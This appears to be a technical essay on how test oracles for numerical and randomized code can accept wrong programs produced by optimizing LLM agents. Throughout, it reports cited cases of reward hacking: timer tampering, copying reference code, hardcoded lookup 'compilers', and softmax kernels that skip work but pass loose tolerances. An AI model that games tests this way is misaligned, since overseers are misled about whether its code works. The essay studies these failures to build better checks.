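# Test Oracles for Randomized and Numerical Code Written by Optimizing Agents

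## Why randomized and floating-point code is hard to test

A test oracle is the rule a tester uses to decide whether a program's outputs are right. The rule is easy to write for a function that sorts a list, because the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. For much other software, nobody can state the right output in advance, often because people wrote the program to find it. Researchers call this the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978 and note that where no specification exists, a person usually has to read the outputs and judge them.

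Numerical programs work with rounded numbers, and randomized programs draw some of their numbers by chance, so two correct programs can give different outputs for the same input. An oracle therefore has to accept a range of answers. This does little harm when a programmer is trying to write correct code, but it matters much more when the author is an agent, a language model that writes and revises code in a loop, and is rewarded for passing the test.

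### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a real number in floating point: a sign, an exponent, and a fixed number of leading digits known as the significand. Most results do not fit, so the hardware rounds each one to a number it can store. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, gives the standard model of a single operation:

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

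Here op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl marks the computed result. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one rounding can introduce. It depends on the format:

| Format | Bits | Unit roundoff | Decimal digits, roughly | Largest magnitude, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 (double precision) | 64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 16 | 10³⁰⁸ |
| fp32 (single precision) | 32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 | 10³⁸ |
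| TF32 | 19 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 10³⁸ |
| fp16 (half precision) | 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 10⁵ |
| bf16 (bfloat16) | 16 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 3 | 10³⁸ |

The roundoffs and ranges come from Carson, and the digit counts come from two blog posts, *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) and *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018). The chip maker NVIDIA describes TF32 as a mode of its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. The numbers stay in memory as fp32, and the hardware reduces them to TF32 precision just before multiplying. A program whose variables are all fp32 can therefore compute a matrix product with no more precision than fp16 offers. People accept such losses for speed. Carson lists an NVIDIA H100 processor at 67 trillion operations a second in fp64 and 1,979 trillion in either 16-bit format, about thirty times as many.

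Once every step rounds, the order of the steps affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* has a sum of three numbers that shows it:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring fp64 numbers are more than 16,000 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. The same article takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and adds them in 10,000 random orders. This produces 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

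A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers at once by splitting them into groups and then combining the partial sums. The small programs that each perform one numerical operation are called GPU kernels, and the programmers who write them can choose how to group the numbers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists several choices that change the grouping, including the size of the blocks a kernel divides a matrix into and the number of running totals it keeps. NVIDIA's matrix library uses different kernels depending on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

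None of this makes a kernel random. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix product 1,000 times on the same data and got the same bits every time. But when it multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the two answers for that row differed by as much as 1,669. Both answers are legitimate, because each output adds up 4,096 products whose absolute sizes total about two billion, and the difference is less than one part in a million of that total.

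In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) specifies where a correct kernel must round and to which format, but leaves open the order and grouping of every sum and whether the hardware fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding. Shi concludes that bit-exact testing is impossible for such code. A test that requires equality with a reference implementation, a trusted program that supplies the expected output, can even penalise the more accurate program. In one bf16 calculation from the training of a language model, Shi found that the kernel under test returned 0.00146484, where an fp64 calculation gave about 0.00146491. The reference, the machine-learning library PyTorch, returned 0.0018158 in bf16, which is 24% too high.

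### Random outputs and what a seed fixes

A randomized program has no single right answer, even in exact arithmetic. A program that draws from the normal distribution may correctly return 0.3 on one call and −1.7 on the next. Its specification is a distribution, which describes how often values should fall in each range over many calls. A single output provides almost no evidence of whether the program meets that specification.

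Dutta, Shi and colleagues, in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, studied how developers test such programs. Developers typically run the algorithm and assert that the result lies in some reasonable range. One test in the study trains a model to play a simple game and requires an average score above 20. Because the training involves random moves, correct code sometimes scores too low and fails. A test that both passes and fails on unchanged code is called flaky. Dutta and colleagues examined 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests in 20 projects and attributed 45 to randomness inside the algorithm. The most common fix was to change the threshold, which in many cases meant loosening it.

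Statistical models are even harder to test. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) point out that people fit these models when nobody can write down the answer, and that an ordinary coding error may leave a believable average and histogram and cause no crash. They turned the advice of a statistics textbook into 17 automatic checks, each testing for a partial sign of correctness. Fourteen can in principle pass on one run and fail on another with the same model, but in practice the vast majority of the tests gave consistent results, so randomness does not make testing hopeless.

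A computer's random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, which produces its whole sequence from one starting number, the seed. Fixing the seed removes the randomness by making the generator repeat the same sequence, so a test can compare the output with a stored value. Dutta and colleagues describe a project whose developers set the seed to 42 and required a training loss of exactly 0.18085284531116486.

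When a test fixes the random seed and compares the output exactly with a stored value, that value depends on how the original program uses the random numbers. Another correct program may draw them in a different order, or use two where the original used one, and fail the test. Developers of a project called PsyNeuLink had repeatedly rewritten an expected value because the sequence of random numbers had changed, even though the seed had not. Dutta and colleagues offered them a wider tolerance, meaning a larger permitted difference from the expected value, but they declined because they wanted to look into every change themselves. That policy is defensible for a team that reads its own test failures, but it is of little use for judging a program that somebody else wrote from scratch.

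A fixed seed can also hide faults, because the test checks only one of the program's possible runs. When Dutta and colleagues removed the fixed seeds from the tests of geomstats, a geometry library, one test that had always passed began to fail. It picked a random point in a space and checked, to within 10⁻⁶, that the point belonged there. One of the library's three numerical back ends used single precision by default and could not always meet that tolerance. The developers agreed that precision was the likely cause and accepted a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

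Rounding differences can change the output even with a fixed seed. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) generated images with six models and compared each image made alone with the one made from the same prompt and seed in a batch. Exact repeats of a run matched bit for bit, but images made alone nearly always differed from their batched versions, though one model was unaffected in two of its three number formats. The clearest case is Emu3.5, which was set to take the most likely option at every step and so used no random numbers. None of its 100 images came out the same alone and in a batch, and the average structural similarity between the pairs was about 0.6, where 1 means identical. Small rounding differences had changed early choices, which then affected later ones. Conde and colleagues judged most of the batched images to be different but equally valid.

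### A sampler that always returns zero

The oracle therefore needs some tolerance, but a badly wrong program can pass within it. Suppose the task is to write a sampler for the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test calls the program 1,000 times and accepts it if the average of the draws is within 0.1 of 0. A program that returns 0 on every call passes this test, because its average is exactly 0.

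A program that always returns zero is a degenerate implementation, meaning code that passes the oracle without doing the specified computation. When the oracle passes such code, the result is a false accept. This test can also produce a false reject, which is the failure of a correct program. The average of 1,000 correct draws has a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032, so the limit of 0.1 is a little more than three standard deviations from zero. A correct sampler will exceed that limit about once in 640 runs, and this rate is the test's significance level. The test's power, the probability of rejecting a given faulty program, is zero for the constant-zero program, which therefore passes slightly more often than a correct sampler.

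Tightening the limit makes the test worse. At 0.01, a correct sampler passes only about one run in four, while code that always returns zero still passes every time. This happens because the test checks only the mean, and the correct mean is zero.

Barr and colleagues define the two mistakes by comparing an oracle with an imagined ground truth that is always right. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They say that, in general, no oracle is both. Shi instead calls an oracle sound if it seldom rejects a correct kernel, which is close to what Barr and colleagues mean by complete. Because usage varies, "false accept" and "false reject" are safer terms.

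### Code that earns its reward by passing

An optimizing process may well arrive at a program that always returns zero, which a human programmer would hardly submit by accident. An agent can be optimized against a test in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure runs the model's code, gives a reward when the tests pass, and adjusts the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. An evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, makes altered copies of those that score best, and discards the rest. The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and generates one attempt after another until one passes.

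*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) shows how much repeated attempts can raise success rates. In each of its 250 tasks, a language model receives a PyTorch program and has to write faster GPU code for it. The code counts as correct if its outputs match PyTorch's on five random inputs. On tasks that chain several operations together, DeepSeek-V3 produced a passing kernel that was faster than PyTorch in 4% of cases with one attempt and 37% with 100 attempts per task. DeepSeek-R1 went from 36% to 72% over ten rounds in which it saw error messages, test results and timings from its previous try. Much of that gain is surely real, since the feedback helped the models repair code that had crashed. But any kernel that passes and runs fast counts as a success, including an incorrect one that passes only because the test is too loose.

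Reward hacking is earning a reward in a way its designer did not intend, which here means passing tests with wrong code. It can happen without any intent to deceive. Returning zero is faster than sampling and passes at least as often, so a search that optimizes for speed and passing tests will select code that returns zero if it ever generates it.

Testers use four main methods. Statistical testing runs a randomized program many times and compares its outputs with the distribution they should follow. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks a condition that every correct output must meet, such as probabilities summing to one. Metamorphic testing runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks how the outputs are related. For example, doubling one matrix must double its product with another. Differential testing, which KernelBench uses, compares the candidate's outputs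 with those of a reference implementation. Researchers devised most of these methods to catch honest mistakes, and it is an open question how well they work on code selected over thousands of rounds for passing them.

All four concern whether the output is right. An agent can also get past a validator, the whole program that accepts or rejects a submission, by tampering with the timer that measures its speed or by rewriting the test files. Isolating the candidate from the system that judges it prevents these attacks, which exploit a different weakness, but the constant-zero sampler would still pass even with perfect isolation.

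## What a passing test shows when the code was selected to pass

The sampler that always returns zero passes its test on every run, so a pass alone does not establish that a program works. How much a pass is worth as evidence depends on where the program came from. When an agent has searched for code that passes, the case for distrust has three premises:

1. The oracle accepts some wrong programs.
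2. The agent's search reaches some of those programs.
3. The reward does not separate them from correct ones.

If all three hold, selection keeps wrong programs along with correct ones, and it favours the wrong ones when they are easier to find or score higher. On a task where correct code is easy to write and runs fast, selection favours correct code.

### The same oracle on an easy and a hard task

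Suppose an oracle passes every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. Let p be the share of an agent's candidates that are correct. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a passing candidate is correct:

P(correct | pass) = p / (p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

Suppose an oracle accepts every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. On an easy task where 30% of candidates are correct, the probability that a passing program is correct is 0.3/0.307, or about 98%. On a hard task where only 0.1% are correct, it is 0.001/0.011, or about 9%, because the wrong programs that pass outnumber the correct ones ten to one. To match the easy task's probability, the oracle could accept only about one wrong program in 43,000 on the hard task.

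A tester rarely knows p, the fraction of candidates that are correct, but can see how many candidates pass. On the easy task, about 31% pass. On the hard task, 1.1% pass, barely more than the 1% that would pass if every candidate were wrong. A pass rate close to the oracle's false-accept rate is a sign that most passing candidates may be wrong, but a tester can recognize it only if someone has measured the false-accept rate.

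Now let the agent generate 500 candidates for each task:

| | Easy task (30% correct) | Hard task (0.1% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates that pass, on average | 150 | 0.5 |
| Wrong candidates that pass, on average | 3.5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one wrong candidate passes | 97% | 99% |
| Chance that a randomly chosen passing candidate is correct | 98% | 9% |

If the search also rewards speed, it keeps the fastest passing candidate. When wrong programs are no faster than correct ones, the program it keeps on the hard task is correct 9% of the time, the same as a random passing candidate. But wrong programs are often faster because they skip work. In the extreme case where every wrong program that passes is faster than every correct one, the search keeps a wrong program whenever at least one passes. That happens in 97% of searches on the easy task, even though a random passing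 program there is almost certainly correct.

These figures treat the candidates as independent draws, but attempts by one model tend to resemble each other. Five hundred attempts might contain forty copies of the same bad idea or none, and this clustering lowers the 99% but leaves the average of five unchanged. But when an agent reads the test results and revises its code in response, the share of its wrong programs that pass can climb well above 1%. If the test is random, even resubmitting an unchanged wrong program gives it another chance to pass.

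### Holes in carefully built validators

The 1% was an assumption. Test writers could make the first premise false by finding and closing the holes in their tests, but the record with GPU kernels suggests that this is hard.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a benchmark that NVIDIA built from 235 kernel problems. They ran their own optimizing agents on it, with several agents working on each problem and each round building on the valid solutions from the last. Their validator compares outputs with a PyTorch reference on several random inputs and rejects an output of all zeros unless the reference output is trivial too. It also monitors the running program, and a language model reads the code for signs of cheating. These checks flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking:

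| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions | What it exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed in a lower precision and converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% | Numerical tolerance |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% | The timer |
| Ran work on a GPU queue that the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% | The timer |
| Saved a correct output and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% | Repeated inputs |
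| Used one of three rarer methods | 29 | 0.7% | Mostly the timer |

The most common exploit was lowering precision, which accounted for 44% of the rejections. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision when the result still meets a tight tolerance, so the oracle's tolerance determines whether such a kernel counts as an optimization or a cheat. At least another 40% of the rejections involved attacks on the timer, which better isolation could prevent. The total includes only what the checks caught, so it does not give the rate of hacking among the submissions that passed.

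Some of these failures can be accidental. In one submission, the program recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later but did not tell the kernel which queue to use. The first run computed the right answer and passed the correctness check. But the recording was empty, so every timed replay did nothing and finished almost instantly. A human programmer could make the same mistake but would probably notice the absurd timing, whereas a search that keeps whatever is fastest would keep the faulty program.

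*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports a subtler flaw in KernelBench, found while training a model on it. The benchmark ran the PyTorch reference and then the candidate, whose output could be placed in the memory the reference had just used, where the correct answer was still stored. A kernel that correctly computed only part of the output would then pass, because the leftover values filled in the rest. Examining the tolerance would not reveal this flaw. Baronio and colleagues fixed it by running the candidate first.

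### How rare programs become common

A second reply is that the holes exist but models rarely exploit them. That may be true at the start of training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, programming contest problems and told it to make a set of visible tests pass, without suggesting that shortcuts were acceptable. Of 4,000 attempts, 37 (0.9%) recognized the test inputs or printed the expected answers directly, and only about half of those passed.

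A low initial rate of hacking gives little protection once training begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode coding problems, in environments with known loopholes, and noted the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner, and a model that began with very little hacking could quickly discover the exploit and use it more and more. Repeated runs of the same recipe also reached that point at different times. Runs with more attempts per problem reached it earlier, which fits the arithmetic above, since a larger group is more likely to contain at least one hack for training to reinforce. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made the hacking worse.

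Both of those studies concern ordinary code with exact outputs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), covers numerical code. Agents based on three leading models worked on 43 KernelBench tasks for 100 steps each and saw only how fast the kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put each kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained. In 73.8% of cases, either the kernel sped up in isolation but training did not, or the full model failed to run. On ten algorithm-design problems, where the agents saw a few test instances and the final score used the whole set, the corresponding figure was 46.8%.

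Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, which is too broad for the present question. Doubling the speed of a correct kernel that accounts for 1% of a model's running time saves at most half a percent, and a small slowdown elsewhere can cancel that. Some of the 73.8% is probably honest work on an operation that did not matter, and the figure does not count wrong outputs. The change over time is more informative. The gap between the share of tasks with an isolated speedup and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100, and most of the later progress was on the measured score alone.

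### Rewards that cannot tell the difference

Under Kevin's reward, a wrong answer could outscore a genuine one. A failing kernel earned zero, and a passing one earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch. The task was to write a new kernel, but a model could copy the PyTorch reference into its answer and earn 1.3, because the copy ran at the same speed as the reference. A genuine kernel running at half of PyTorch's speed earned 0.8. The first models that Baronio and colleagues trained were small, including a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and these models frequently copied the reference. They also wrapped broken kernels in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed.

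The training method made this worse. It was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes a group of attempts at each task, 16 in this case. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt. If a share q of the group passes with equal rewards and the rest earn zero, each passing attempt has an advantage of

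√((1 − q) / q)

This is 1 when eight of the 16 pass and √15, or about 3.9, when only one passes. Training therefore reinforces a single hacked kernel on a task the model cannot solve almost four times as strongly as each success on a task it solves half the time.

Baronio and colleagues give this as the likely cause of the hacking they saw, though they did not test it in isolation. They switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators or a fallback. Because they made both changes, their results do not show how much each contributed. Kevin concerns numerical code, but the copied kernels' outputs were correct because PyTorch had computed them. Kevin therefore supports the claims about reward and selection but has no bearing on whether tolerances are too loose.

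In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, most of the rewarded programs were wrong. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on short Python exercises from a collection called MBPP. The prompt contained one test and the other tests stayed hidden. A solution earned 1 for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 for every hundred characters of code. They ran the training ten times from different random seeds and evaluated the resulting models on 60 new exercises. In seven runs, the final model passed the visible test on 90–100% of the exercises but passed all the tests on only one of the 60 (1.7%). In two runs, the final model passed no tests, and in the remaining run it passed the visible test on 8% of the exercises.

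A correct solution and a program that hardcoded the one expected answer earned the same reward, except for a length term that slightly favored the hardcoded program. GRPO can magnify that difference. Once every attempt in a group passes, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales differences of a few thousandths up to the order of one.

The main part of SpecBench, which tests general programming, provides the clearest case of selection discarding better work. Agents built 30 systems, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel, and could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the features. In one search for a C compiler, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers.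 It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it over a real compiler the agent had written earlier, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

Changing the reward can attack this premise directly. Jiang and colleagues repeated the MBPP experiment with a penalty based on the model's internal activations. After each solution, the training program appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes". A small classifier used the activations at that point to estimate the probability that the solution was a cheat, and the reward fell by ten times that probability. Two of the ten runs ended in hacking, compared with seven of ten without the penalty. One run passed nothing, and the other seven produced models that mostly solved the exercises they appeared to solve. The average share of exercises on which every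 test passed rose from 1.2% to 28.5%. With so few runs, a difference in hacking at least this large would arise about 7% of the time even if the penalty had no effect.

Selection by a score does not always increase hacking, either. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an automated search repeatedly rewrote the software around a language model and kept the versions with the best numeric grade. Later versions hacked less on kernel tasks that were not used in the selection. The designers had deliberately separated the score that an agent optimizes during a task from the grade that selects agents, and a hacked kernel earned nothing towards that grade. The third premise therefore did not hold, so the result limits the argument without contradicting it. The researchers could not identify which rewrites had reduced the hacking.

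### Wrong code that nobody selected

Models that haven't been trained to pass tests also write wrong code that passes them. Before starting their reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues collected about 41,000 contest solutions from Qwen3-8B that passed the visible tests. A second language model judged about 24,800 of these to be honest attempts, but 8,354 of those, about a third, were wrong. Qwen3-8B had up to three tries at each problem, with feedback on failures, so there was a little selection for passing, but far less than over the thousands of attempts in a training run.

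*Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of hacking. Its monitor looks for more specific signs, such as values copied from the visible tests into the solution. By that standard, much of the gap between visible and hidden test results in SpecBench is not hacking. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written features separately, and they failed when combined.

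This weakens any claim that optimization is the source of wrong passing code, but not the selection argument, which does not depend on the agent cheating. An honest mistake that passes earns the same reward as a hard-coded answer that passes, so training reinforces both. If that argument is right, the share of wrong programs among those that pass will grow as selection continues, but the evidence for this is limited. In Jiang and colleagues' contest data, shortcuts made up 40% of passing solutions before training and 82–91% during training without a penalty. However, the two figures come from different sets of problems. The prompt also told the model that recognizing the test inputs was acceptable, so the figures measure how strongly training amplifies a shortcut that is already allowed. A direct comparison for GPU kernels would count the numerically wrong kernels among those that pass, with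 and without selection, using the same oracle and tasks. None of the kernel studies described here made that comparison.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

Baronio and colleagues saw less hacking after moving to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but it did not disappear. On tasks that chained several operations, the model rewrote the simple steps and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. SpecBench found a similar pattern across many models. Nearly all of them passed almost every visible test, and stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge exam, lost fewer points on the hidden tests, though even the strongest lost some. In the kernel study from the same group, most isolated speedups brought no real gain for any model, with the share ranging from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Those models date from late 2025, and their successors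 may do better.

Harder tasks counteract the benefits of a more capable agent. In SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden test results among the worst tenth of runs widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that attempts to obtain the answer instead of working it out are rare on easy problems and concentrated on the hardest ones.

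The two findings are consistent because the arithmetic depends on p, the share of candidates that are correct, and p depends on both the model and the task. On a fixed task, a stronger model raises p, which makes a pass better evidence of correctness. But p falls again if users then give the model harder tasks. A low rate of false passes on routine kernels is therefore weak evidence about kernels that no one has written before, where p is likely to be smallest and a fast passing result is most likely to be selected.

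## Numerical tolerances and the wrong outputs they accept

Most tests of GPU kernels compare numbers with a rule built into PyTorch under the name allclose. If x is the candidate's number and y the reference's, the two match when

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol × |y|

The candidate passes when every pair of numbers in the output matches. The tester chooses the absolute tolerance, atol, and the relative tolerance, rtol. For large y, the relative term dominates, and a match requires a fixed number of correct digits. For small y, the absolute term dominates. The tester can't drop the absolute term, because a correct answer of exactly 0 would then allow no rounding error. But with this term, a candidate that returns 0 matches wherever |y| is smaller than atol.

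### Four measures of error

For an output x and a correct value y, absolute error is |x − y| and relative error is |x − y| / |y|. Norm-wise error divides the size of the whole array of errors by the size of the whole correct array, where size often means the square root of the sum of squares (the Frobenius norm). Error in ULPs (units in the last place) is the number of steps between adjacent floating-point numbers needed to get from x to y.

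These measures can rank the same wrong answers differently. Softmax, a common operation in language models, turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. If a row holds 393,216 equal inputs, every output should be 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Here are three values that a bf16 program might return for one of them:

| Returned value | Absolute error | Relative error | Distance in bf16 ULPs |
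|---|---|---|---|
| The correct value, rounded to bf16 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2% | less than 1 |
| 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | about 13,900 |
| A value 384 times too large | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 38,300% | about 1,100 |

Of the two wrong answers, 0 has the smaller absolute and relative error. But its error in ULPs is more than ten times the other's, because floating-point numbers are so dense near zero that a great many lie between 0 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. With atol set to 0.01, all three values pass.

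Relative error has its own problem near zero, where a harmless absolute error looks enormous. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found this when checking kernels written by language models. To avoid division by zero, they never divided by less than 10⁻¹², and three correct convolutions then appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

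### Softmax kernels that skip the work

KernelBench sets atol and rtol to the same number, which Agarwal and colleagues give as 10⁻⁴ for fp32 and 10⁻² for the 16-bit formats. They ran five model configurations on the benchmark's first 60 single-operation problems in bf16. On four of these problems, every correct output is so small that an array of zeros passes:

| Problem | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in fp32 | Zeros pass in bf16 |
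|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.02 × 10⁻⁶ | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 3.98 × 10⁻⁵ | yes | yes |
| Minimum reduction | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | no | yes |

The softmax problem has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers, so a typical correct output is about four thousand times smaller than the bf16 tolerance. The relative term cannot make the check stricter because it only adds to the allowed error.

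Two incorrect generated kernels passed because of this tolerance. One divided each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately. Each row of a correct softmax sums to 1, but these rows summed to 384, the number of chunks. The outputs were hundreds of times too large but still far below the 0.01 tolerance. The benchmark scored the kernel as 1.741 times faster than the baseline, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues thought it was their best result.

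The other kernel scored 283 times the baseline's speed. It wrote only 0.3% of its output, and its rows summed to 0.0026 instead of 1. One chunk of 1,024 numbers is 0.26% of a row, so the kernel may have filled in one chunk per row correctly and stopped. The researchers investigated it only because a 283-fold speedup is physically impossible for softmax, which spends most of its time moving data. A kernel that skipped half of each row would not have shown such an obviously impossible speedup.

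KernelBench's cheating detector missed both kernels because it looks for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels made none. They came from ordinary sampling of models that had not been trained against this test. A training run could quickly make such kernels more common. Under the reward that Baronio and colleagues used, the second kernel would have received more than 280, while a correct kernel with the median verified speedup of 1.235 would have received about 1.5.

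As a replacement, Agarwal and colleagues propose checks that do not depend on the scale of the output:

- The norm-wise error must be below 2%, and the largest single error must be below 5% of the largest correct output.
- The share of the output that the kernel wrote must match the share of nonzero numbers in the reference.
- Where the operation guarantees some condition, such as rows that sum to one, the output must meet it.

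An array of zeros has a norm-wise error of exactly 100% however small the correct outputs are, so it fails the error limits. The check on the share of output written could not have detected the first kernel, because that kernel's rows sum to 384, which means it filled in all 384 chunks. Agarwal and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that any one of the three checks would have detected both kernels.

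The error limits can also accept wrong outputs when the correct output mixes large and small numbers. Suppose the correct output contains a single 1 and 399 copies of 0.001. A candidate that returns the 1 correctly but replaces every 0.001 with 0.0001 has a norm-wise error of 1.8% and a largest error of 0.0009. It passes both limits even though 399 of its 400 numbers are 90% too small.

Test writers can also change the task so that correct outputs are large compared with the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues built 12 problems of their own from recommender systems, and in one of them the largest correct output was 0.0125, barely above the bf16 tolerance. After they enlarged the starting values, the largest correct output in every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

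### How much error a correct program makes

Whether a correct program can meet a limit of 2% or 5% depends on the input. Suppose one step of an fp32 program should produce 1.000001 and the next step subtracts 1. The nearest fp32 number to 1.000001 is about 1.00000095, so the program returns about 0.00000095 instead of 0.000001, which is almost 5% too small. The subtraction is exact, but it magnifies the relative error from the earlier rounding.

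The condition number measures this magnification. It is the largest relative change in the output that a given small relative change in the inputs can cause, divided by the relative change in the inputs. For a sum, it equals the total of the terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the sum. In the example that is 2 / 10⁻⁶, or two million. Multiplying by the fp32 roundoff of 6 × 10⁻⁸ gives 12%, so a 5% error is unremarkable. Mathematicians call a problem with such a large condition number ill-conditioned.

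Conditioning belongs to the problem. To judge the algorithm separately, numerical analysts use backward error: how far someone would have to change the inputs to make the computed output exactly right. Take the dot product a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, which gives one entry of a matrix product. Every multiplication and addition introduces a factor (1 + δ) with |δ| at most u, the unit roundoff. No term goes through more than n operations, so, ignoring terms of order u², the computed result is

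a₁b₁(1 + θ₁) + … + aₙbₙ(1 + θₙ), with each |θᵢ| ≤ nu

This is the exact dot product for slightly different inputs, with each bᵢ changed by a relative amount of at most nu. The backward error is therefore at most nu, whatever the order of addition. The ordinary error follows:

|computed − exact| ≤ nu × (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|)

Dividing both sides by the exact result shows that the relative error is at most nu times the condition number. Nu depends on the algorithm, and the condition number depends on the input.

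The allclose rule scales its tolerance by the result, whereas this bound scales by the sizes of the terms. The two agree when all the terms have the same sign, but when large terms cancel, a correct program's relative error can exceed any fixed rtol.

### Grades for matrix libraries

*How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) turns this bound into a test. The BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) is the standard interface for matrix operations, and chip makers supply their own implementations, often without source code. An implementation's grade depends on its error in each entry of a matrix product AB. In the table, ε is the unit roundoff of the output format, and f(n) is a factor that grows with the matrix size n.

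| Grade | The error in row i, column j is at most f(n) × ε times |
|---|---|
| A | the total absolute size of the products that make up that entry |
| B | the largest number in row i of A times the largest in column j of B |
| C | the largest number in A times the largest in B |

For grade A, the test requires f(n) to stay below n, as in the derivation above. The existing BLAS test program uses the same bound but sets f(n) to 1/√ε. In fp64 that is about 10⁸, so a library's results can lose half their digits and still pass.

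The lower grades accept zeros in some places where grade A does not. Let a row of A alternate between 1 and 2⁻ᵏ, and a column of B between 2⁻ᵏ and 1. Every product is 2⁻ᵏ, so the correct entry is n × 2⁻ᵏ. Grade A compares the error with that small number, but grade B compares it with 1 × 1. Once 2⁻ᵏ falls below ε, an implementation can return 0 and still meet grade B.

Demmel and colleagues observed a more extreme version when they tested two research programs, Ozaki I and II, which imitate fp64 multiplication on hardware for 8-bit integers. On 32 × 32 matrices whose entries ranged from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, both programs returned all zeros. The error was measured in units of ε times the sum of the products' absolute values, with a limit of 32. A plain loop had an error of 1.6, while the two programs had an error of 9 × 10¹⁵. This is 1/ε, the error that an array of zeros always has when all the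 products are positive.

Demmel and colleagues revised their tests several times to lower the chance of a false accept. One test, meant to detect Strassen's algorithm, contained 16 entries that should be exactly zero. Strassen's algorithm saves multiplications by adding and subtracting blocks of the matrices, which leaves small residues where large numbers should cancel. It got 15 of the 16 entries wrong. An audience member at a talk then suggested setting every output below a threshold to zero. With that change, and with the rows and columns rescaled first, the algorithm got all 16 right. Demmel and colleagues responded by making half of the 16 correct values tiny but nonzero, and the altered algorithm got those eight wrong. They haven't proved that their tests catch every trick, but they expect that code for recognizing the hard cases would take more time than it saved.

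Five production libraries, including NVIDIA's cuBLAS, earned an A at every size and scale tested. This shows that an oracle much stricter than allclose can accept fast production code, at least for fp64 matrix products.

The method does not carry over directly to 16-bit kernels. The roundoff of bf16 is 1/256, so for sums of 256 terms or more, nε is at least 1. The bound then permits an error as large as the terms themselves, and an array of zeros earns an A. Kernels usually avoid such errors by adding in fp32 and rounding to bf16 once at the end, for which a much tighter bound holds:

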